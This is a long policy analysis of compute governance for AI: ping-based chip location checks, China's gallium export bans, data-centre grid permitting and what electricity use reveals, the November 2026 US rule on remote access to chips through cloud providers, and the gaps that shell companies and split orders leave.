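The US now relies on licensing data, tips, intelligence and overseas visits to find smuggled chips. Many American politicians want to add location checks. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains how he and his colleagues compared the available methods. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software all failed on security, among other things.

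In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but they cannot make it look nearer than it is because they cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

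The method needs a secret key inside each chip, or smugglers could have another machine near the server answer for the chip. Officials would also have to decide what to do when a chip stopped replying, since its owner might have smuggled it, unplugged it or put it behind a strict firewall. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than the method did. CSET still recommends inspections as a follow-up.

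The technology for verifying a chip's location is close to ready. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that a software-only version was feasible and fairly cheap. According to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in November, Nvidia privately told Congressman Bill Foster that tracking was technically doable, although the industry opposes requiring it. Staffing could be a bigger obstacle. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to investigate every suspicious result, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency as extremely short of resources.

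Critics also point out that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The commentary also calls real-time tracking unfeasible at scale. That second objection is weaker against ping-based checks, which require only an occasional reply that rules out China as the chip's location.

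Some researchers have also proposed chips that record how they are used. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the owner's account of what it had trained. This is still a research idea, much further from use than location checks. It is aimed at large training runs and would reveal little about someone running a downloaded model on 16 chips.

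The main US bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose ping-based checks, on-site audits or another method. It would also have to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed where it should. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passed.

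Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can hide chips, or bring them back, before the inspectors arrive. The duty also applies only when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it would probably miss most chips that are already abroad.

Congress was negotiating over the measure in November as part of the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If the final law includes the March text and takes effect this winter, the first compulsory checks might not happen until the winter of 2027–28.

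### China's control of gallium

China has used the same kind of lever against the US. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the US. The ban resembled the foreign direct product rule because China threatened to punish companies in other countries that passed the materials on to American buyers.

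China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, as relations with the US improved, and has now extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in place, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. The suspension covers only the general ban, so exporters presumably still need licences.

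A Chinese researcher quoted by Global Times called the extension a sign of goodwill. But an extension of only two months also lets China threaten to bring the ban back. The US has to consider that threat when it tightens its own controls. Rhodium Group, a research firm, thinks fear of retaliation is one reason the US may not commit to strict enforcement.

Both countries weaken their leverage when they use it, because the other side then has a reason to build its own supply. US leverage is probably more durable, because other countries could recover gallium from ores they already process, while ASML took decades to develop its most advanced machines and still has no competitor in making them.

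### Do the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters of chip controls think the US can use its lead in computing power to stay ahead during a critical period. Many of them expect AI models to do more and more of the work of building their successors, in which case a lead of a year or two could be decisive. Opponents such as Huang expect slower, more ordinary progress. They argue that controls push China to make its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American ones.

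Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects how the computing power installed in the US would compare with all the computing power available to Chinese firms under a lenient policy and a strict one. Under the lenient policy, Chinese firms could rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the strict one, the US would restrict rentals, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

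| US policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip-making grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate whatever the US does, strict controls give the US a larger advantage in every case. But suppose strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, and it would grow slowly without them. The US would then have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy. With strict controls, it would have given up its Chinese sales for a bigger lead in the years before. So the disagreement depends largely on whether US policy changes how hard China works on its own chips.

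*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the decision to sell H200s to China helped Chinese laboratories in the short term but did not appear to alter the country's drive for self-sufficiency. China has itself restricted imports of American chips, and it had made domestic chip production a national goal by 2015, years before the US restricted AI chips. Export controls may still have made that goal more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers more customers, and relaxing the controls now would not necessarily undo those effects.

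The evidence that controls delay competitors is better, though much of it concerns Moonshot alone. Moonshot still trained K3, the strongest open model of its time, after almost four years of controls. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* points out that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. It accepts that controls can delay a competitor and remain useful for chip-making equipment, but argues that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

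The value of delaying an open-weight model depends on what people do with the extra time. If the next major Chinese model arrives six months later, software companies have six more months to use closed models to find and fix security flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. The delay gives them no extra time to prepare for GLM-5.3 or any other model that is already public.

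## Does control of electricity and land give leverage over AI?

A finished data centre can't be smuggled to another country the way chips can, and its owner needs permission from public authorities to use the land, connect to the grid and run backup generators. Governments can therefore decide whether and where companies build large data centres. They have much less control over what happens inside, because electricity use gives only a rough idea of how many chips are running and almost no idea of what they are computing. By late 2026, governments were often using these powers, but to hold down electricity bills and protect the environment rather than to make AI safer.

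### Which permissions does a data centre need?

In the US, a large data centre usually needs three kinds of approval.

| Approval | Who usually decides | When | What the authority can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | Town or county | Before construction | Enforce conditions, such as noise limits |
| Environmental permits | State agency | Before construction, with later renewals for some permits | Fine the owner or refuse a renewal |
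| Grid connection | Utility, under state and federal rules | After engineering studies, often years before full use | Interrupt the supply, if the law or contract allows it |

The grid connection is often the slowest step. The utility has to work out whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and the developer may have to wait for new ones. The region may also need new power plants, which have their own queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that plants that opened in the US in 2023 had typically applied for a connection about five years earlier. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in queues worldwide, including power plants, batteries and data centres.

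Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of 55 gigawatts. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's November outlook raised the projection to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

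The local effects are much larger than one would expect from the 3% figure. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction in 2025 will use 20 times that, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*.

Much of the new capacity is going into a small number of places. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA has counted 93 large "AI factories" with a total projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, or about 540 megawatts each on average. The IEA tracks such sites by satellite, so a government could find them even without their owners' cooperation.

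### What can a regulator infer from 50 megawatts?

Suppose a developer asks for a 50-megawatt connection. Some of the power will go to cooling and other equipment. Engineers describe this overhead by dividing a site's total energy use by the amount its computers use, and the result for a modern data centre is generally between 1.1 and 1.8, according to the IIR's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*. At 1.3, about 38 megawatts would be left for computing. With H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each, that gives:

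38,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 kilowatts ≈ 30,000 chips

At the efficiency assumed earlier for training, 30,000 H100s could reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in under ten days. The same site could instead run almost 1,900 copies of Kimi K3 on H200s, which draw about as much power as H100s. A regulator who knows only the size of the site's power connection can therefore tell that the site is big enough to matter.

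The estimate is rough. Raising the overhead from 1.1 to 1.8 lowers the number of chips from about 36,000 to 22,000. The type of chip matters even more. If the owner installed Nvidia's newer B300s, at about 2 kilowatts each, the site would hold only 19,000 of them but could do the work of nearly 48,000 H100s. Developers also tend to ask for a bigger connection than they first need and fill the building gradually, so the regulator would have to check how much power the site actually uses.

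A utility could probably tell an AI data centre from one that streams video by metering rapid swings in power use, though not from a monthly bill. The IEA reports that the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, which does not happen in ordinary data centres. Telling training from inference would be much harder, since both cause large swings. Owners are also installing batteries to smooth out their demand, which would hide the pattern from a meter outside the building. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

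Electricity use also does not show how much work the AI is doing. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, while newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A limit in megawatts would soon allow far more simple answers than the regulators who set it had expected.

Electricity records might be more useful for catching smugglers. If a company imports 50,000 H100s for a data centre, the chips should draw more than 60 megawatts when they are all working. If the site uses only 10 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, uninstalled or somewhere else. An inspector would know which site to check, but would still have to find out which explanation is right.

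### What have governments done with this power?

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees electricity transmission between states. In June 2026 it told regional grid operators to fix their rules for connecting data centres, but did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. FERC's David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

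The operators replied on 16 November. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, proposed to study requests from large users and power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, users who bring their own generating capacity, and making costs more transparent (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These proposals concern reliability, speed and cost, and treat an AI laboratory much like any other customer that needs a lot of power.

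States have been adopting special tariffs, which set the price and terms of supply, for large electricity users, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. AEP Ohio's tariff makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they ask for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for lines that a data centre turns out not to need. Such tariffs probably do little to limit AI, because electricity is a small part of AI's cost.

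Some rules also let a grid operator curtail large users, or cut their supply, when power is short. Texas passed a law in 2025 that allows this in emergencies for new users of 75 megawatts or more. FERC has also approved an interruptible service for large users in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central US. But in October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large users that had not matched their demand with new generation. FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Curtailment is meant to prevent blackouts and applies regardless of what the user is computing.

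New York went further on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide pause on large data centres. State officials stopped issuing discretionary environmental permits for sites that can use 50 megawatts or more while they study the effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). ECOS's *New York governor issues first statewide moratorium on large scale data centers* also lists noise as a concern.

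The order does not affect projects whose applications were already complete, and towns can still issue their own permits. It also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including those of the Empire AI research consortium (MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*). These exemptions come closest to regulating what AI is used for, but they depend on the general purpose of the building, and a research cluster could also train a dangerous model.

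New York had nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre requests in its connection queue in May, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Even so, the biggest data centres have mostly gone elsewhere, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), so the state's moratorium may have had little effect on the industry's plans. Fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions, but most restrictions in force are municipal (Data Center Watch, 2026, in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*).

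Voters have been even less welcoming to data centres. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, and only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to CNBC and Bloomberg reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ten Ohio cities and villages changed their charters to restrict large data centres after a campaign by the group Conserve Ohio, several with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Anger over electricity bills also helped Democrats win control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on construction.

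*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control as the main complaints about data centres. Some voters may also worry about AI itself, but the ballot measures would apply equally to a building full of ordinary servers.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year on matters such as energy, water and waste heat, but not on which models they train or run. The threshold is low, since 500 kilowatts is enough for only about 400 H100s. If the EU wanted a register of places capable of serious AI work, it could add a question about chips to the existing report.

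### Could a grid connection depend on AI safety?

A government could go further and connect a large data centre to the grid only if the owner accepted conditions about AI. It might ask the owner to report the number and type of chips, or forbid anyone on the site to train a large model without safety tests. The owner would have good reason to agree, because an expensive data centre earns nothing without power. The IEA already suggests offering faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain. A government could make the same offer to owners who report their chips.

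Reporting seems much easier to justify than safety tests. Grid operators need to know how quickly a site will fill up, and the IEA wants technology companies to disclose more to improve forecasts. A count of chips would help with both forecasts and AI policy. Safety tests have nothing to do with the grid, and the engineers and accountants at a utility commission lack the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they would have to rely on a specialist body such as CAISI.

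US law might also be an obstacle. If FERC saw discrimination in a plan based on how much generation a user had brought, it would probably object to one based on which models a user trained. A safety condition looks hard to defend under existing law, though Congress could give regulators the power to impose one.

Timing is also a problem, because the authorities have most influence before construction, when nobody may know who will use the building, let alone which models they will train in ten years. A permit could impose duties that continue after the building opens, but the authorities would need a way to enforce them. Cutting off the power would affect every customer on the site, including those who had done nothing wrong, and backup generators could keep some of them running. Fines would be more practical, though the owner may be only a landlord who doesn't know what the tenants' customers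 are doing.

Developers can also build elsewhere. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium in 2026 because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill, and other places that need jobs may be just as keen to host one. A condition that covered the whole US or EU would be harder to avoid than one town's, but it would still give companies a reason to build abroad, especially for training, which does not have to happen near users.

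Data centres can also generate their own electricity. The IEA estimates that gas plants built on site could supply them with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the US. If those plants ran constantly, they would meet 13% to 24% of the average demand projected for data centres that year. They are hard to build because gas turbines are scarce and a 100-megawatt data centre needs 130 to 170 megawatts of generators for a reliable supply. The plants also need land and usually air-pollution permits, so owners who avoid the grid operator must still deal with the town and the state environmental agency.

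The shortage that gives governments this influence may ease as well. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connections could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts now waiting to connect. Developers who could choose among several quick connections would have less reason to accept conditions on AI.

None of this affects people who run models on a small scale. The 16 chips needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 draw about 20 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars.

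## Can cloud companies serve as the checkpoint?

A cloud company that rents out the 16 chips that run a copy of Kimi K3 knows who is paying and can switch them off within minutes, whereas a grid operator will never notice them. Researchers have therefore proposed that cloud companies check their customers much as banks do. In November 2026, the US government made such checks necessary for many data centres abroad, though the new licence requirement starts only at roughly 760 H100 chips. That threshold is low enough to obstruct the training of a large model, but a customer can still run dozens of copies of a model that someone else has published without reaching it.

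### Four jobs for a cloud company

Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It would apply to customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government would adjust that threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a cloud company can stop renting out a chip at any time or limit how much computing power a customer gets.

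*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and several colleagues, develops the idea by giving cloud companies four roles. As securers, they would protect their machines and their customers' weights from theft. As record-keepers, they would record how much computing power each customer rents and pass some of this information to the government. As verifiers, they would check what customers say about their work, such as a claim that nobody is using a cluster to train a model above a legal threshold. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

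Once a developer has published a model's weights, a securer can no longer protect them, so the other three roles matter more for open models. Record-keeping is the easiest because cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing. Verification is harder, but Heim and colleagues argued that a cloud company could learn a good deal without reading its customers' data. Billing records show how much computation a customer has used. Network traffic can help distinguish training from inference, because chips training a model together constantly exchange results, while separate copies of a finished model mostly exchange data with users. Even with this information, the company may not know which model the customer is running.

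### What became of the 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made some of this compulsory. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal rested on an executive order Donald Trump signed in January 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, and on Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The 2021 order still gave the department a legal basis for the identity checks, but the department does not appear to have finished the rule.

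A year later, the US brought back customer checks as a condition of licensing some advanced chips for China. The Chinese recipient must apply "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). It must stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American officials can see little of what a data centre in China does, so this condition depends heavily on the recipient's honesty or its wish to obtain more chips.

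### How the November 2026 rule works

Until November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 chip could rent one in Malaysia. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power did not fall under US export law, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, narrows that position. It requires a licence to supply the chips that make the rental possible, but does not treat the rental itself as an export.

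Suppose a Finnish cloud company orders 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and plans to rent 500 of them to a Chinese laboratory. The company selling the servers needs a US licence if it knows about the plan. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so the seller can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. If the Finnish company finds its Chinese customer only after the chips arrive, it needs a licence itself. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, however small the server's share of American content.

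The licence requirement begins when a data centre supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the other countries in Country Group D:5. Group D:5 lists countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and Cuba. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers computing power rented through an intermediary. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications above the limit case by case, so a licence is still possible.

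An operator can't stay below the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the bureau counts "linked data centers" as one site. Linked data centers share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Ten linked sites that each provided a Chinese customer with 100 H100s would count as providing 1,000.

It is less clear whether the bureau will add different customers together. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the limit as applying to the computing power that "an entity" receives, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" in the plural. If the bureau adds all Chinese customers together, a cloud company with eight customers of 100 chips each would need a licence. If it counts them separately, each customer could have more than 700 chips before the company needed one. Morrison Foerster expects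 companies to comment on how the bureau measures the limit, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. Other data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less of one to a company that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

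A separate part of the rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. The exemption applies only to this licence requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still have to consider the limit on Chinese customers.

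### The gap inside the United States

Data centres in the US seem to fall outside these requirements. The licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, although the bureau uses the phrase "wherever located". Nvidia does none of these things when it sells chips to a data centre in Virginia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also describes the target as data centres "in third countries". Nanos and colleagues state that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

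A Chinese laboratory that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Thailand without a licence could therefore apparently rent them in Virginia. This may be less worrying, because American courts have jurisdiction over the data centre and officials could act much faster than they could in Thailand. But officials would first have to learn that the laboratory was renting the chips, and the 2024 proposal would have required the cloud company to find out.

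| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Suppliers of the chips, and data-centre operators if the use changes |
| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in listed countries |
| When it applies | When a foreign customer opens an account, with extra reports for some training | Above 12 million TPP |
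| Data centres in the US | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Foreign cloud companies | Covered only as resellers of US services | Covered if they use restricted chips |

Congress may fill the gap. The House of Representatives has passed a bill from Republican Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Senate has not yet passed the bill, under which the government would no longer have to tie every restriction to a shipment of chips.

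### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Nvidia's newer GB200 systems reach the 12 million TPP threshold with fewer chips. Each of their Blackwell processors performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 5,000 by 8 gives a TPP of 40,000, so 300 processors reach the threshold. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer could use four full racks without the supplier needing a licence, but not five.

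The new limit is more than a hundred times lower than the one in Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

The limit is also low enough to make large training runs impractical. A customer with 760 H100s would need more than a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, by which time the model would probably be out of date. Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories that rely on rented chips abroad will therefore need licences or another source of computing power.

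Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3 fits on 16 H200s, so a customer could run 47 copies and stay below the limit. The number of copies depends on the chips' memory, which TPP does not measure. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200 but only 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy would need three servers of eight chips, and the limit would allow only 31 copies. A customer could therefore run more copies of a large model under the limit by choosing chips with more memory relative to their speed.

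Each of those 47 copies of K3 would need about 208 billion operations to process a token, or two per active parameter. If the chips reached a tenth of their theoretical speed, a cautious assumption for inference, the copies together would process around 360,000 tokens a second, or about 220 billion a week. That is a thousandth of the traffic on OpenRouter in late November, but it would be plenty for a hacking group or a medium-sized company. A Chinese developer with tens of millions of users would need much more, and its suppliers would need a licence.

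The bureau also had this kind of use in mind, since it refers to computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. But the same number that rules out almost any large training run affects inference only on a commercial scale.

Open weights create a larger gap, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on which model is running. A French inference provider can fill a data centre with copies of K3 for its French customers without the limit applying, and Moonshot doesn't have to rent any chips.

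SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories might train models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the firm's research, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Training at home would rely on Chinese-made, licensed or smuggled chips, which cloud companies elsewhere can't monitor.

### Chip sellers have gone further than the rule

The limit of 760 chips may matter less in practice. Some sellers of Nvidia chips have told specialist cloud companies that they will not supply any company that rents even part of its capacity to Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays this from CNBC, which cited two unnamed people. Nvidia had earlier refused to supply only customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

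Other companies have become cautious too. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and Stan reports that the rental price of a B300 has fallen by about 7% in a month.

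Many companies sell cloud computing, but nearly all of them want chips from Nvidia. A cloud company that might lose its supply has a strong reason to turn away Chinese customers, even if the law would allow it to keep them. The government therefore gets much of its leverage over cloud companies from the more concentrated chip industry that supplies them. Turning these customers away could also stop the small-scale inference that the rule permits.

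This caution could cut off a Chinese hospital that wants to rent eight chips to study X-rays, along with a military contractor. The sellers' policies also may not last. Sellers adopted them within days of a complicated rule, when nobody knew how the bureau would enforce it, and those with unsold stock may become less strict once they understand what is legal.

### Shell companies and divided orders

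Customers can lie about who they are, and investigating a suspicious one can take a long time. One example is Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia had trouble finding. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement quoted by ABC News. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, but Megaspeed had already had time to import huge numbers of chips.

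The new rule would make it harder to openly build a business like Megaspeed's. A Singapore address is no defence if the computing power goes to Chinese companies, and data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate direct and indirect ownership. But a cloud company's compliance department mainly has company registers, payment details and whatever documents the customer provides, and it can't search offices or question witnesses. Banks still have the same difficulty with shell companies after decades of similar rules.

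A company that actually moves its headquarters out of China may have Chinese founders, staff and investors but no Chinese parent. The bureau can examine who controls it, but no definition will separate every company that has left China from those that have only changed their registered address.

Customers can also split their orders. A laboratory that wanted 10,000 H100s could rent just under 760 from each of 14 cloud companies. This would be a poor way to train a single model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are much slower than connections within a building. If the laboratory did join the sites, they might count as linked, but each cloud company would see only its own part.

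Dividing the order has almost no effect on inference. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so 14 cloud companies could host more than 650 copies of K3, with each company below the limit. To detect this, someone would have to combine the records of all 14. Banks face a similar trick when customers split a large deposit into small ones, and they deal with it partly by reporting to a central authority. The November rule creates no comparable register of everyone who rents AI chips. A government could create one by requiring cloud companies to report their larger customers, as Egan and Heim suggested, but the foreign companies in this example would have to take part.

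### Clouds that don't depend on American chips

A rule for American cloud companies alone would push some customers towards foreign ones. The November rule reduces this problem because it applies wherever the chips are used, and most cloud companies around the world use American-designed chips. The US has also threatened import restrictions and tighter limits on chip supply for countries that tolerate evasion.

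The threat is much weaker against a cloud company that uses Huawei's chips, or one in China with smuggled Nvidia chips that it never expected to replace legally. The more chips Chinese manufacturers can produce, the more customers will have an alternative. These cloud companies are short of chips now and probably serve Chinese customers first, but they could still find room for a foreign customer who needed only 16 chips.

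Enforcement elsewhere also depends on local governments. Singapore's police helped the Commerce Department carry out on-site checks at Megaspeed, which American officials could hardly have done alone. Countries that hope to attract data centres may be less eager to help if inspections drive customers away. Stan also reports that China has threatened countermeasures over the rule, so governments in the region may face pressure from both China and the United States.

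### Would lower limits invade privacy?

Checks at the current limit would affect few people. Featherless's example of a company running GLM-5.2 on four rented chips implies a price of about $1,900 per chip per month. At that price, 760 chips would cost $1.4 million a month. Few individuals spend that much on computing, and a cloud company would normally want to know who such a large customer is anyway, if only to make sure it gets paid.

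To cover a single copy of K3 on 16 H200s, the government would have to reduce the limit to about 250,000 TPP, 47 times lower. The chips would cost about $30,000 a month, which many ordinary start-ups, universities and hospitals spend. These customers would have to hand over ownership details, and cloud companies would have to store those details safely. Large cloud companies could absorb the cost more easily than specialists such as CoreWeave.

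An even lower limit would cover people who rent one or two chips to experiment with small models, and some of them have good reasons to stay anonymous. A journalist, for example, might want to analyse leaked documents without leaving a record for the government. Officials would also have to keep lowering the limit as small models improved.

A government could reduce the intrusion by separating the duty to keep records from the duty to report them. Cloud companies might verify every customer whose usage exceeds a modest limit, but release the details only under a court order and report automatically only above a much higher limit. Investigators would then have records to search after an attack, but no advance warning about customers below the reporting limit.

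### What the customer's name leaves out

A cloud company that knows a customer's real name still knows little about what the customer is doing with the chips. The exemption for recommender systems makes this an immediate problem. ByteDance, for example, needs chips to recommend videos and also develops large language models, and the same chips can do both. If it rents 5,000 chips for recommendations and uses some of them for a language model at night, when fewer people are watching videos, the cloud company's customer list will look the same.

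The cloud company could look for changes in network traffic or in how heavily the chips are used, as Heim and colleagues proposed. These changes might reveal a large training run that lasted for weeks. Distinguishing a recommender system from a language model answering questions would be harder, because both serve many short requests, and modern recommender systems use some of the same methods. The cloud company could ask to inspect the software, but customers have trade secrets to protect. Some newer chips can also keep data encrypted while they process it, so even the cloud company can't read it.

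Fraud and hacking are even harder to detect from a customer's identity. The customer may be a reputable company, but someone may have stolen its account or an employee may be misusing it. Often the customer is an inference provider with thousands of users. In the accountant's case, the cloud company knows which inference provider rents its machines and how many hours they run. It has no reason to know that the accountant exists, and it can't check individual requests without breaking into its customer's service.

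## What could be required of companies that run open models for others?

An inference provider can read customers' requests and refuse to answer them. A cloud company that only rents out machines normally can't do either. Governments could require inference providers to check their customers' identities, keep records, watch for abuse and refuse to run certain models. The largest providers already have most of the technology to do this. These requirements would work best against casual misuse, because a determined user can run a downloaded model privately or find a provider in another country.

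### Who can read the accountant's question?

Customers can buy answers from open-weight models in several ways. Developers such as Moonshot sell access to their own models. Amazon and Google offer other companies' models through their clouds, and specialist providers mostly run models made by others. Routers such as OpenRouter pass each request to a company that runs the chosen model, often the cheapest or fastest one.

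| Seller | Examples | Runs the model? | Can it read requests? | Whom it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Moonshot, DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Its account holders |
| Large cloud | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI | Yes | Yes, though contracts may limit this | Mostly businesses with billing accounts |
| Specialist provider | Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten | Yes | Yes, though contracts may limit this | Mostly application companies |
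| Router | OpenRouter | No | Yes, while passing them on | Software developers with accounts |

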